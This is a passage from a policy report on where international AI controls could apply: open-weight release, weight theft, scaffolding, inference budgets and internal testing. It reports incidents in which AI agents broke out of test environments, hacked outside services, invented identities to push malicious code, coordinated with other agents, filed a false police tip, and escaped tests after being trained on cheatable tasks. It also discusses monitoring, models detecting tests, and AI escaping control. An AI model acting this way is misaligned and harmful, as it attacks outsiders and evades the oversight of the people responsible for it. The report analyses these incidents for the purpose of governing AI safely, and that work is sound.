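Defenders of release often propose judging a model by its marginal risk, the harm it enables beyond what people could already do with existing models, search engines and books. If an equally capable model is already public, another one adds almost no risk, and keeping it private would give up its benefits for almost no gain in safety. OpenAI gave this comparison more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases.

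The trouble is that small additions accumulate. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this themselves, and warn that a series of releases could reach high or critical levels of danger without any one of them being a clear jump. Scores on Epoch AI's general index of ability show how this can happen:

| Open-weight model | Released | Score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 142.19 | – |
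| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 145.81 | 3.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.46 | 0.65 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.22 | 1.76 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.60 | 3.38 |

No step exceeds 3.62 points, so a rule that allowed gains of up to 4 points would have passed every model. The steps add up to 9.41 points, more than the 8 points by which open-weight models trailed closed ones on average in early 2026. The scores are also uncertain by several points, and the uncertainty ranges of neighbouring models in the table overlap, so each developer could have said its model was not clearly better than the previous one. The ranges of the first and last models, however, do not overlap.

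The marginal-risk test suits a company deciding whether to release one model, because the company cannot undo what others have published, but it does not suit an agreement between states, which would cover the whole series of releases. States would need to set a fixed ceiling on what any published model can do before the first model crosses it, because after that each similar model adds little further risk.

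### Theft of weights

Someone who steals weights gets much the same thing as someone who downloads them, but the developer hasn't chosen to release them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and takes a little over two hours to send over a fast office connection. The thief would then need about thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold the model, plus some more to run it comfortably, and many firms could rent that many.

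Theft may do less damage than publication, because a thief who wants an advantage, such as a spy agency, has reason to keep the file secret, whereas publication gives it to millions of people. But theft can also be worse, because it can reach a company's strongest unreleased models. The thief would then no longer lag behind the company, and other governments might not find out for months.

A ban on publication therefore depends on the security of every developer it covers. Suppose, for illustration, that ten developers hold models of a certain ability, and each has a 5% chance per year of publishing its weights or losing them to a thief who does. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one developer's weights become public is about 40% in the first year (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 79% within three years. Having fewer holders would reduce the risk. With two developers, the three-year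 probability is 26%. Even if security were perfect, others could partly get around the ban through distillation.

### The four questions for weak and strong models

The answers depend on what the model can do. Here a "weak" model is one that would lack any catastrophic capability even after a determined owner tried their best to add one, as OpenAI's team did with gpt-oss. A "strong" model has such a capability or could gain it that way.

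| Question | Releasing a weak model | Releasing a strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary to a dangerous system? | No | Not for the developer, but often for people who could not train one |
| Product dangerous, at once or after slight alteration? | No | Yes |
| Safe whatever the operator wants? | Yes, because it lacks the ability | No, since no known safeguard lasts |
| Harmless below some amount? | Yes, in any number of copies | No, one public copy is enough |

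Releasing a strong model's weights is intrinsically dangerous, more clearly so than any kind of training considered so far, because it gives everyone the whole capability at once and the developer's good intentions make no difference afterwards. Releasing a weak model's weights is not intrinsically dangerous, so treating the two alike would either give up the benefits described above or allow an irreversible mistake.

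A control on release therefore requires testing each model before publication, including modified versions of it. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test. The test would also need a margin for error, because a published model can become more capable later if people apply better fine-tuning methods and scaffolding or give it more computing time. Nobody can reverse its release at that point.

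## Scaffolding and inference compute

People can make a trained model more capable without changing its weights, by giving it tools, letting it work for longer or having it try again. If this could turn a harmless model into a dangerous one, controls on training and release would miss an important source of danger.

### What people add to a finished model

An agent works in a loop of actions and results. Its tools determine which actions it can take, from running code to operating a laboratory robot. Memory lets the loop run longer. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when the record of a task grows too long, the scaffold prompts the model to summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary.

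A user can also give the model more inference compute. The model may write out more reasoning before each action, find and fix its own mistakes during one long attempt, or make many short attempts from which a test or another model picks the best. Some scaffolds run several copies of a model in different roles. The evaluator METR uses one called Triframe, described in its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). One copy suggests a strategy, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The software then carries out only the highest-rated action.

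### Compute-equivalent gain

These additions help with different tasks, so their effects on test scores are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted them all into training compute. Their "compute-equivalent gain" is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to bring the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

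1. Take a model with training compute C and record its score on a test.
2. Add the enhancement and record the new, higher score.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute a model would need to reach the higher score without the enhancement.
4. Divide: compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

Davidson and colleagues give LATS as one example. It is a scaffold that explores a tree of possible actions, tests the results and returns to the most promising branch. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS outperformed GPT-4 when GPT-4 was given only a few worked examples in its prompt. They estimate that GPT-4's training took ten times as much compute as GPT-3.5's. If GPT-3.5's training compute is C, then C′ is more than 10C, and the gain is more than 10.

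LATS used about 80 times as much inference compute per problem. Whether that takes less compute than a larger pretraining run depends on how many problems someone wants to solve. Suppose LATS had the same effect on the 400-billion-parameter model from the first section. Each 1,000-token answer would take an extra 6.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, while a pretraining run ten times as large would take an extra 3.2 × 10²⁶. The scaffold would use less compute in total for the first five billion answers, even before counting the extra compute needed to run a larger model. A company with a billion users would soon pass that number, but someone who wanted help with a single attack would not need nearly that many answers.

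Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. These figures are rough because they come from other researchers' published results, and each applies only to certain tasks. Toolformer, a small model with access to a calculator, a search engine and a translation system, had a gain of more than 20 on factual and mathematical questions but almost none on translation. The measure also fails for tasks that a bare model could not do however much it was trained, such as mixing chemicals without a robot.

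Scaffolds had clear limits in 2023. Davidson and colleagues describe tests in which agents could search a file system for a password but none managed to create a Bitcoin wallet.

### Larger token budgets

Researchers now usually vary the number of tokens a model may use on a task and record how its score changes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, did this at AISI, using one simple scaffold throughout. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic more tokens than published tests normally allow:

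| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

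The first two gains varied widely between models, and the mathematics test had only 12 problems. The small gains in software may understate the importance of tokens there, because the usual budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on the two software tests rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On medical advice, however, every model stopped improving within the usual budget, probably because it couldn't check its answers, whereas a programmer can run the code.

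Feedback also made repeated attempts more useful. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model resubmit its answer raised the score by 9.3 points without feedback and by 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right. A hacker usually gets this feedback, since they can see whether an attack got into the system.

Token budgets have a particularly large effect on hacking performance. AISI estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon on short hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

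These budgets are affordable. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular in March 2026, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. About 8% of the tasks were solved only after the first 10 million tokens. Returns diminish, because each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points. But even at $60 per 50 million tokens, a billion tokens would cost $1,200, and AISI's fitted trend suggests that a billion or more would be enough for work that takes a person a week.

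More tokens may help attackers more than defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested agents on hacking challenges and on a defensive exercise in which they searched security logs for traces of an attack. Larger token budgets raised success at hacking but did not meaningfully improve defence, where agents often kept searching after missing the key clue. The evidence on defence comes from a single exercise, and defenders can also use hacking agents to find their own weaknesses.

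### Different scaffolds, same model

Measurements of how much the scaffold's design matters vary more. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. METR compared its own plain scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the products that Anthropic and OpenAI built around their models, and found neither product significantly better. When METR repeatedly resampled the results for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat a simple loop in 50.7% of the samples. Quadrupling the token budget to 32 million also barely changed the result, so the large gains in hacking don't carry over to every kind of software work.

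Scaffolds often differ more in cost than in success rate. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared three open-source scaffolds running the same models. Their success rates were within 8 percentage points, but the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed a public leaderboard that runs 18 models under several scaffolds. In the strongest cases, a scaffold designed for one kind of task matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the price. Gundlach and colleagues equate this saving with roughly two years of ordinary progress in running models more cheaply, but warn that designers may have fitted some of these scaffolds too closely to the tests.

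A good scaffold can still make up for a weaker model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a stronger AI system wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, and with the best of them, GPT-5.4-mini outscored an unscaffolded GPT-5.4 on all four tests. The gains were largest where the scaffold could turn the reasoning into fixed rules. The result shows that a scaffold can improve performance more than a step up in model size, but not that the smaller model would match the larger one if both had scaffolds.

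### Whether newer models need less scaffolding

If better models could do without elaborate scaffolds, more of their ability would come from training, where an agreement could control it more easily. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, gives some evidence that they can. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores on a set of programming tasks ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. With Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, they ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The comparison is loose, because the survey included more scaffolds for the older model, whose lower scores also left more room for improvement.

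Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, ran a more careful test. They held the model, hardware and time constant while agents built machine-learning systems, then added one feature at a time. Letting the model read files and run code itself made by far the largest difference. Once it could do that, no search strategy or team of agents brought a significant improvement. A single agent did well enough to win a medal in the original human competitions on 55.7% of tasks, compared with 33.3% for three agents that could message each other.

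The single agent also matched or beat four elaborate open-source scaffolds with every leading model that Brilliantov and colleagues tried. One scaffold did slightly better with the smaller Gemma 4, but the margin could be chance. The records of the runs show that the strong models planned their own search, trying unusual ideas and then refining the good ones. The scaffolds would have made them do the same, which may explain why they didn't help. Developers now train models to use tools, and Brilliantov and colleagues think this training replaces much of what programmers once built by hand.

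In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found evidence against this trend. Starace predicted that the strongest models would depend least on their scaffold, then tested five models on questions that require web searches and reading files. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed the score of Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model tested, by 28 percentage points, more than for either weaker Anthropic model. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14 points. Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which probably made scaffolds that impose a plan look more useful than they would normally be.

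On balance, elaborate scaffolding seems to matter less for newer models, though basic tools remain essential. Token budgets have become more important. AISI found that newer models achieve more than older ones with the same number of tokens, and also gain more from extra tokens. On The Last Ones, the average number of steps completed with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%, which AISI notes required no particular skill from the operator. Training therefore creates much of the ability to use a large budget, and anyone who can pay for the tokens can then use that ability.

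### Ord's two kinds of inference scaling

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the consequences of spending more on inference depend on when developers spend the money. If they spend it when customers use the model, each task becomes more expensive. A hundredfold increase in inference per task means that the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, so a powerful new model would spread through the economy more slowly. The first systems to match human workers might even cost more than the workers. Stolen or published weights would also be worth less to anyone who wanted to use them on a large scale, because they would still have to pay for the inference.

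Ord makes an exception for people who need only a few answers, such as someone seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon. They could spend heavily on those few tasks, so more models would be good enough for them. The same economics apply in the LATS example. This exception matters most for the catastrophes an agreement would aim to prevent.

Using more inference compute also weakens the link between a model's training compute and its ability. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that performs like one trained with 10²⁷ because it uses 10,000 times as much inference. He cites an earlier estimate by Epoch AI that ten times the inference is equivalent to about 3 to 10 times the pretraining. Four tenfold increases would then be equivalent to between 81 and 10,000 times the pretraining, a range that includes Ord's factor of 1,000. In practice the gains often level off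 after two or three such increases, and getting past that point takes more research. For this reason, and because the models with the most training can use extra inference too, Ord does not recommend abandoning compute thresholds.

Developers can instead use the extra inference compute during training. A model produces better answers when it runs for longer on each question, and distillation can train a new model to give those answers quickly. The developer can then repeat the process with the new model. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. Its network guided a search through possible moves and was then trained to predict what the search had found. After 40 days, its playing strength was 5,185 on the Elo scale, where the best humans were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the final network still played at 3,055, about the level of a professional.

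Nobody knows how far this works for language models. A game of Go has a clear winner, but many useful tasks can't be scored automatically. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) tested one step of the process on artificial puzzles. A model could learn to match another model of the same size that had a simple scaffold, though a model may need more reasoning steps to reproduce what a scaffold does. If the process worked repeatedly, a company could greatly improve its best model without outsiders noticing. For control purposes, this second kind of inference belongs with post-training because it changes the weights.

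### Rules for the inference stage

Current laws say little about either kind of spending by users. Ansari compared the compute thresholds in the EU AI Act, a revoked American executive order and Britain's emerging code, and found that none of them covers inference. In early 2025, Caputo had noticed a related gap in the EU's rules on general-purpose AI, which cover "models" although systems and agents may be replacing models as the main source of risk. The gap is narrower than the text of the Act implies. Ord notes that, under the accompanying code of practice, developers should account for inference compute when they assess a model.

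Ansari assessed twenty mechanisms that rules for this stage could use to monitor inference, verify reports about it or restrict it. Fifteen rely on technology that large providers already run, mostly for billing and security. Providers count the tokens in each request, identify the account behind it, limit the rate of requests, filter outputs and control which tools an agent may use. A regulator could build on these systems fairly quickly. However, Ansari rated most of the mechanisms alone. A second rater checked seven and rated two of them one grade more cautiously.

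The mechanisms work only if the provider cooperates. Ansari found none that would be adequate against a capable state running its own models, which is the case an international agreement has to cover. The mechanisms also don't apply to people who run open-weight models on their own computers. Monitoring every request would also intrude on users' privacy far more than monitoring a handful of training runs.

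### Ordinary software or the last step to a dangerous system

The case for leaving scaffolding unregulated starts with how easy it is to make. AutoGPT, an early scaffold, was the most popular project on the code-sharing site GitHub in April 2023, and models can now write scaffolds themselves. Banning only advanced scaffolds would achieve little, because a simple loop with access to files and code does nearly as well, and extending the ban to simple ones would cover a few dozen lines of ordinary code that millions of people could write from memory. Licensing wouldn't help either, because the same loop can repair software or attack it, so an inspector could not tell a dangerous scaffold from a harmless one.

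Scaffolding can supply the last missing part of a dangerous system. In 2023 chemists connected GPT-4 to web search and a robot that handles liquids. According to Davidson and colleagues, the agent could take a one-line instruction to make ibuprofen, look up a procedure, write the robot's code and interpret the results. GPT-4 alone could only have described the steps. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that companies may need to protect their best scaffolds as carefully as their model weights, and note that Claude Code's scaffold leaked by accident in March 2026.

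The evidence supports a narrower version of this second argument, in which scaffolds and tokens can make a model dangerous only if it is already close to dangerous. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving well before its 100 million tokens ran out, apparently because it lacked the ability to go further. A later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks. Scaffolds and tokens could determine whether a model near the threshold is dangerous, so anyone assessing such a model has to include them. The chemistry example also required a robot and reagents, which a government can license without trying to license the software that connects them.

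### The four questions

| Question | Scaffolding | Large inference budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary to a dangerous system? | Yes for an agent, but a simple loop is often enough | Often, for long tasks such as attacking a network |
| Product dangerous, at once or after slight alteration? | Only with a model that is nearly dangerous already | Only with a model that is nearly dangerous already |
| Safe whatever the operator wants? | No | No, though a provider can refuse or limit requests |
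| Harmless below some amount? | No useful amount | Yes for a given model, but newer models need fewer tokens for many tasks |

Agents need scaffolding in the way that atomic bombs needed steel and electricity. Like steel and electricity, scaffolding has many ordinary uses and does little on its own to bring anyone closer to a catastrophe, so it is not intrinsically dangerous.

Large inference budgets come closer to being classed as intrinsically dangerous, because computing can be measured and the amount sometimes determines whether an attack succeeds. But the budgets that matter in AISI's tests cost tens of dollars, far too little for inspectors to notice among the billions that companies spend on inference. A token limit could work as a condition of access to a closed model, because the provider already counts tokens. It cannot be enforced on a strong model once the weights are public,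 so any test before release has to allow for large budgets.

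## Testing, internal use and public deployment

The objection to controlling pretraining implied that the dangerous act is running a strong model. Public release raises the number of people running it from a few thousand to perhaps a billion, which is a reason to intervene then. But every test before release also involves running the model, often with its safeguards switched off, so waiting until release is right only if a model does little harm while its developer is the only one using it.

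### The case for acting before release

Testing just before release suits products that mainly endanger their buyers, such as cars and toys. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that a powerful model can harm the public even if it has no customers. A thief could steal the weights, or employees could misuse the model in secret. Even during training, an agent could pursue a goal nobody gave it, sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside computers. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens have to meet security rules long before they have a product, and METR wants the same for AI developers.

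METR also points out that training is harder to undo than use. A company can end the danger from internal use by switching the model off, but the weights still exist and someone can steal them. METR accepts that testing before release is probably necessary, but it wants companies to test for dangerous abilities earlier, before widespread internal use at the latest. It also wants them to forecast a model's abilities before training it.

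Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, made a similar case in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). A company may prefer to keep its best model to itself so that the model speeds up its own research and not its competitors'. Stix and colleagues worry that a model with hidden goals could use its role in research to escape control, or that a company could gain enormous power before any government noticed. They recommend that companies limit who and what may use an unreleased model, and tell selected government bodies what it can do.

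An unreleased model may also behave worse than the version customers get. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have completed their safety training. Inside the company, such a model may have access to source code and large computing clusters. In 2026 METR had a tester spend three weeks inside Anthropic looking for ways a model could start a "rogue deployment" there, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*.

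*Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the European think tank CFG, proposes intervening even earlier, with governments defining which systems nobody may build. One of its examples is Meta's LLaMA, whose weights spread further than Meta intended. It also predicts agents that keep learning after release, which would make any pre-release test out of date.

### The hacking tests of July 2026

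Until the summer of 2026, these arguments rested mainly on reasoning. In July, OpenAI models under test broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic then searched its records and found four cases in which Claude models had entered real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that one outside partner had built all four tests. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it online.

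The UK AI Security Institute had an incident of its own, described in UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The institute had asked agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of the runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
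| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages to real people, some with harmful files attached. Another agent left public notes offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

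The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour. It found no resulting harm. UK AISI adds that in several cases only human vigilance had narrowly prevented success.

The setting contributed a great deal to how the agents acted. The institute had given them internet access and had the developers' filters against hacking switched off, to measure the most the models could do. The prompt included no instruction to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt implied that the task had no solution within the rules. However, agents also acted this way in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

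It is less clear how far the model treated the targets as fictional, but a mistaken belief about the setting does not fully explain the attacks. When AISI replayed the scenario that October and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall. Anthropic edited the record of one of its own incidents to make it clearer that the systems were real, and Mythos 5 still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater chance of doing harm.

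These cases support METR's main point, since strangers became targets during tests meant to make models safer. They are weaker evidence about catastrophe, because the attack on the software project failed and none of the incidents involved an attempt to cause deaths or escape human control permanently.

### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes other incidents, which took place outside hacking tests. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the hacking tests.

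The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, which was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it visited a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip suggesting that it had seen someone near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's instructions, which prohibited logging in, buying anything or entering personal data, but did not mention submitting forms.

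The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The case shows that a model can bother outsiders without being especially capable or having a hostile task. But sending a false tip that lands in a spam folder is far from a catastrophic capability. The case is better evidence about monitoring, because a company that takes months to notice a false police report could also be slow to notice something worse.

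### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent reached the live internet while still in training. It was practising search tasks on a stored copy of the web and was not meant to have live access, but it got through a gap in the restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

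OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any internal use that involved tools. ChatGPT and other public services continued as normal. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from the Chinese news site 千龙网, reports that monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI rated the incident less severe than its earlier ones and decided not to restart the affected run.

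The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that its frontier training now has no live internet access, that its strongest models continually test the barriers, and that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. Such precautions use a lot of compute. In August, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored.

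This incident narrows the claim that training is hazardous in itself. The hazard comes from reinforcement learning for agents, not from pretraining, because a large reinforcement learning run contains an enormous number of small deployments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

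### How much the setting explains

The five episodes differed in how the models came to be online:

| Episode | What the model was doing | Internet access | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Test | Blocked, but the models broke out | Five services hacked |
| Claude in a partner's tests, disclosed July to September | Hacking test | Open by mistake | Unauthorised access to outside systems |
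| UK AI Security Institute, July | Hacking test | Open on purpose | No harm found |
| Claude on websites, disclosed October | Evaluations and internal use | Available | Minimal, including a false police tip |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning | Blocked, but with a gap | Contact with a public chatbot |

A working barrier would have prevented most of these effects, which suggests that the hazard comes from the setting. Anthropic's records also support this view. The company searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and tests unrelated to hacking, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found the same four break-ins and nothing else as severe. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the search was very large.

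According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), hacking tests stand out because they reward persistence and ingenuity in getting round obstacles, and because evaluators run them many thousands of times.

Still, a low rate of serious harm per agent can add up to a large risk across many agents. If each of the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's internal platform had a one-in-a-million chance per day of doing something seriously harmful, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of at least one such event in a month would be about 59%.

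Models can also behave differently in the same setting. In the British test, all seven models faced the same kind of challenge, but Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs that went wrong. Training is one likely source of such differences. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 reinforcement learning tasks that it could pass by cheating. In later simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy an automatic grader. The version from before that training misbehaved less, and so did several of Anthropic's public models. When Anthropic reviewed its real training tasks that spring, it flagged over 10% of them for faults such as being broken or allowing cheating.

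Barriers also have to contain the models inside them, and a test environment that contained one model may not contain the next. A reactor's shielding, by contrast, faces the same radiation every year. UK AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

### The view that danger lies in use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, take nearly the opposite position to METR's in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and think most of its danger comes from how people use it. A marketer and a fraudster may ask a model for the same persuasive email, so safeguards in the model cannot distinguish between them. The defences that work against fraud, such as email filters, browser warnings and the security of the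 recipient's computer, therefore apply after the email is written.

Their example of an accident is a program that hospitals bought to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the developer's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so part of its apparent accuracy came from doctors who had already spotted the infection. A hospital trial revealed the problem, which could not have been found by checking the size of the training run.

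Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to models that pursue the wrong goals. They argue that a system has to prove reliable in less important work before anyone gives it control of something important, and that a system that took instructions to absurd extremes would fail at that earlier stage. They also think that restricting AI to a few approved developers would be hard to enforce and would make society more fragile, because everyone would depend on those few. According to Ansari's summary, the researcher Sara Hooker argues that capability can emerge from how people use a model as well as from how a developer trained it.

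The 2026 incidents partly support them. A careful maintainer stopped the malicious code and a spam filter stopped the false tip, and neither defence required knowledge of the model's training. Good security in the wider world will also protect people from models that no agreement covers.

But the idea of granting systems more access step by step, as they prove reliable, fits the incidents badly. The British institute gave new models the access that older ones had handled without trouble, and the new models used it differently. Defences at the point of use also require someone there to operate them. Email has filters, but a company's secret use of its own model has no outside check unless the company arranges one. For an engineered pathogen, the last line of defence is a health service treating people who are already infected, so even someone who strongly favours defences at the point of use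 would want some protection earlier.

Whether rules should apply to use or to earlier stages depends on the kind of harm. Rules on use suit fraud, bad medical software and most misuse of ordinary models. But if a model has a capability that could cause a catastrophe, waiting for harmful use would mean relying on every later defence to work.

### Internal use under European and Californian law

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model is put on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. "Putting into service" includes a company's own use of a system within the EU, so internal use is not automatically exempt.

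The rules for general-purpose models are less clear. An explanatory passage at the start of the Act exempts a developer's own model if it serves purely internal processes, is not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights. It says that models posing "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones, should always carry the relevant duties, but it also excludes models still in research and development before they reach the market.

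Matteo Pistillo, who co-wrote the Apollo paper, concluded that the Act covers internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions. Ansari accepts this reading but finds that nobody has worked out how the duties would apply while a company is running a model. A developer that trained and used a model only in California would probably have no duties under the Act until it offered the model, or a product built on it, in the EU.

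California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework explaining how they review catastrophic risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The framework must also explain how they manage the risks of internal use, including the risk of a model evading oversight. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months.

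The same law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but it defines these incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured. Deception by a model counts only if the model uses it to subvert its own developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. On a plain reading, neither the false police tip nor the attack on the software project would qualify, because nobody was hurt and the people deceived did not work for the developer.

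Neither law requires a company to get permission before it starts using a model internally. Both rely on the company to assess its own model, which has become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

### The four questions

The answers depend on who runs the model. "Strong" means the same as in the table on releasing weights, and "public use" here means access through the developer's service.

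| Question | Testing and internal use of a strong model | Public use of a strong model through a service |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary to a dangerous system? | Usually, because reinforcement learning and testing both involve running it | No, a developer can keep the model to itself |
| Product dangerous, at once or after slight alteration? | Yes, if the model can act outside its environment or staff misuse its output | Only if the safeguards fail |
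| Safe whatever the operator wants? | No, the developer controls the barriers and can remove them | Partly against users, but not against the developer |
| Harmless below some amount? | No useful amount, since one run can be enough | No useful amount, since one harmful answer can be enough |

Running a strong AI model without safeguards and with access to the outside world meets the definition of intrinsically dangerous. It puts the model's full capability into operation, and the British test shows that an operator with good intentions may still lose control of what happens next. The definition does not cover running AI models in general, since people routinely run weak ones without any risk of catastrophe.

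Public use of the same model behind working safeguards resembles the large power reactor of 1946, which was safe only under supervision. The comparison understates the model's risk, because misusing the reactor would have taken years, while a user who gets past a model's safeguards can benefit immediately, although the provider can cut off that user's access.

Public release is therefore too late for the first check on a strong model. An agreement could instead apply from the first internal run with tools, so that the same conditions cover reinforcement learning, testing and staff use. It would not be sensible to ban testing, because any control on release depends on knowing what the model can do. The agreement could require sealed environments, live monitoring and outside inspection, and treat any unexplained internet connection as a violation, regardless of the developer's intent.

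## Research on better methods, and research done by AI

The 1946 board listed research on atomic explosives as dangerous and left research with tracers and small reactors free. It could divide research by subject because hardly anyone outside a weapons programme needs to know how to design a bomb. AI research is harder to divide this way, because a more efficient training method works as well for a homework tutor as for a system that attacks power stations. A similar list for AI would need another criterion, such as how much compute the research uses or how much of it AI systems do.

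### How fast methods improve

Better network designs, training procedures and data steadily reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, measured it using more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023, which recorded how well language models predicted two standard collections of text. The compute needed to reach a given score had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. A halving time converts into a yearly gain like this:

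yearly gain = 2^(12 / halving time in months)

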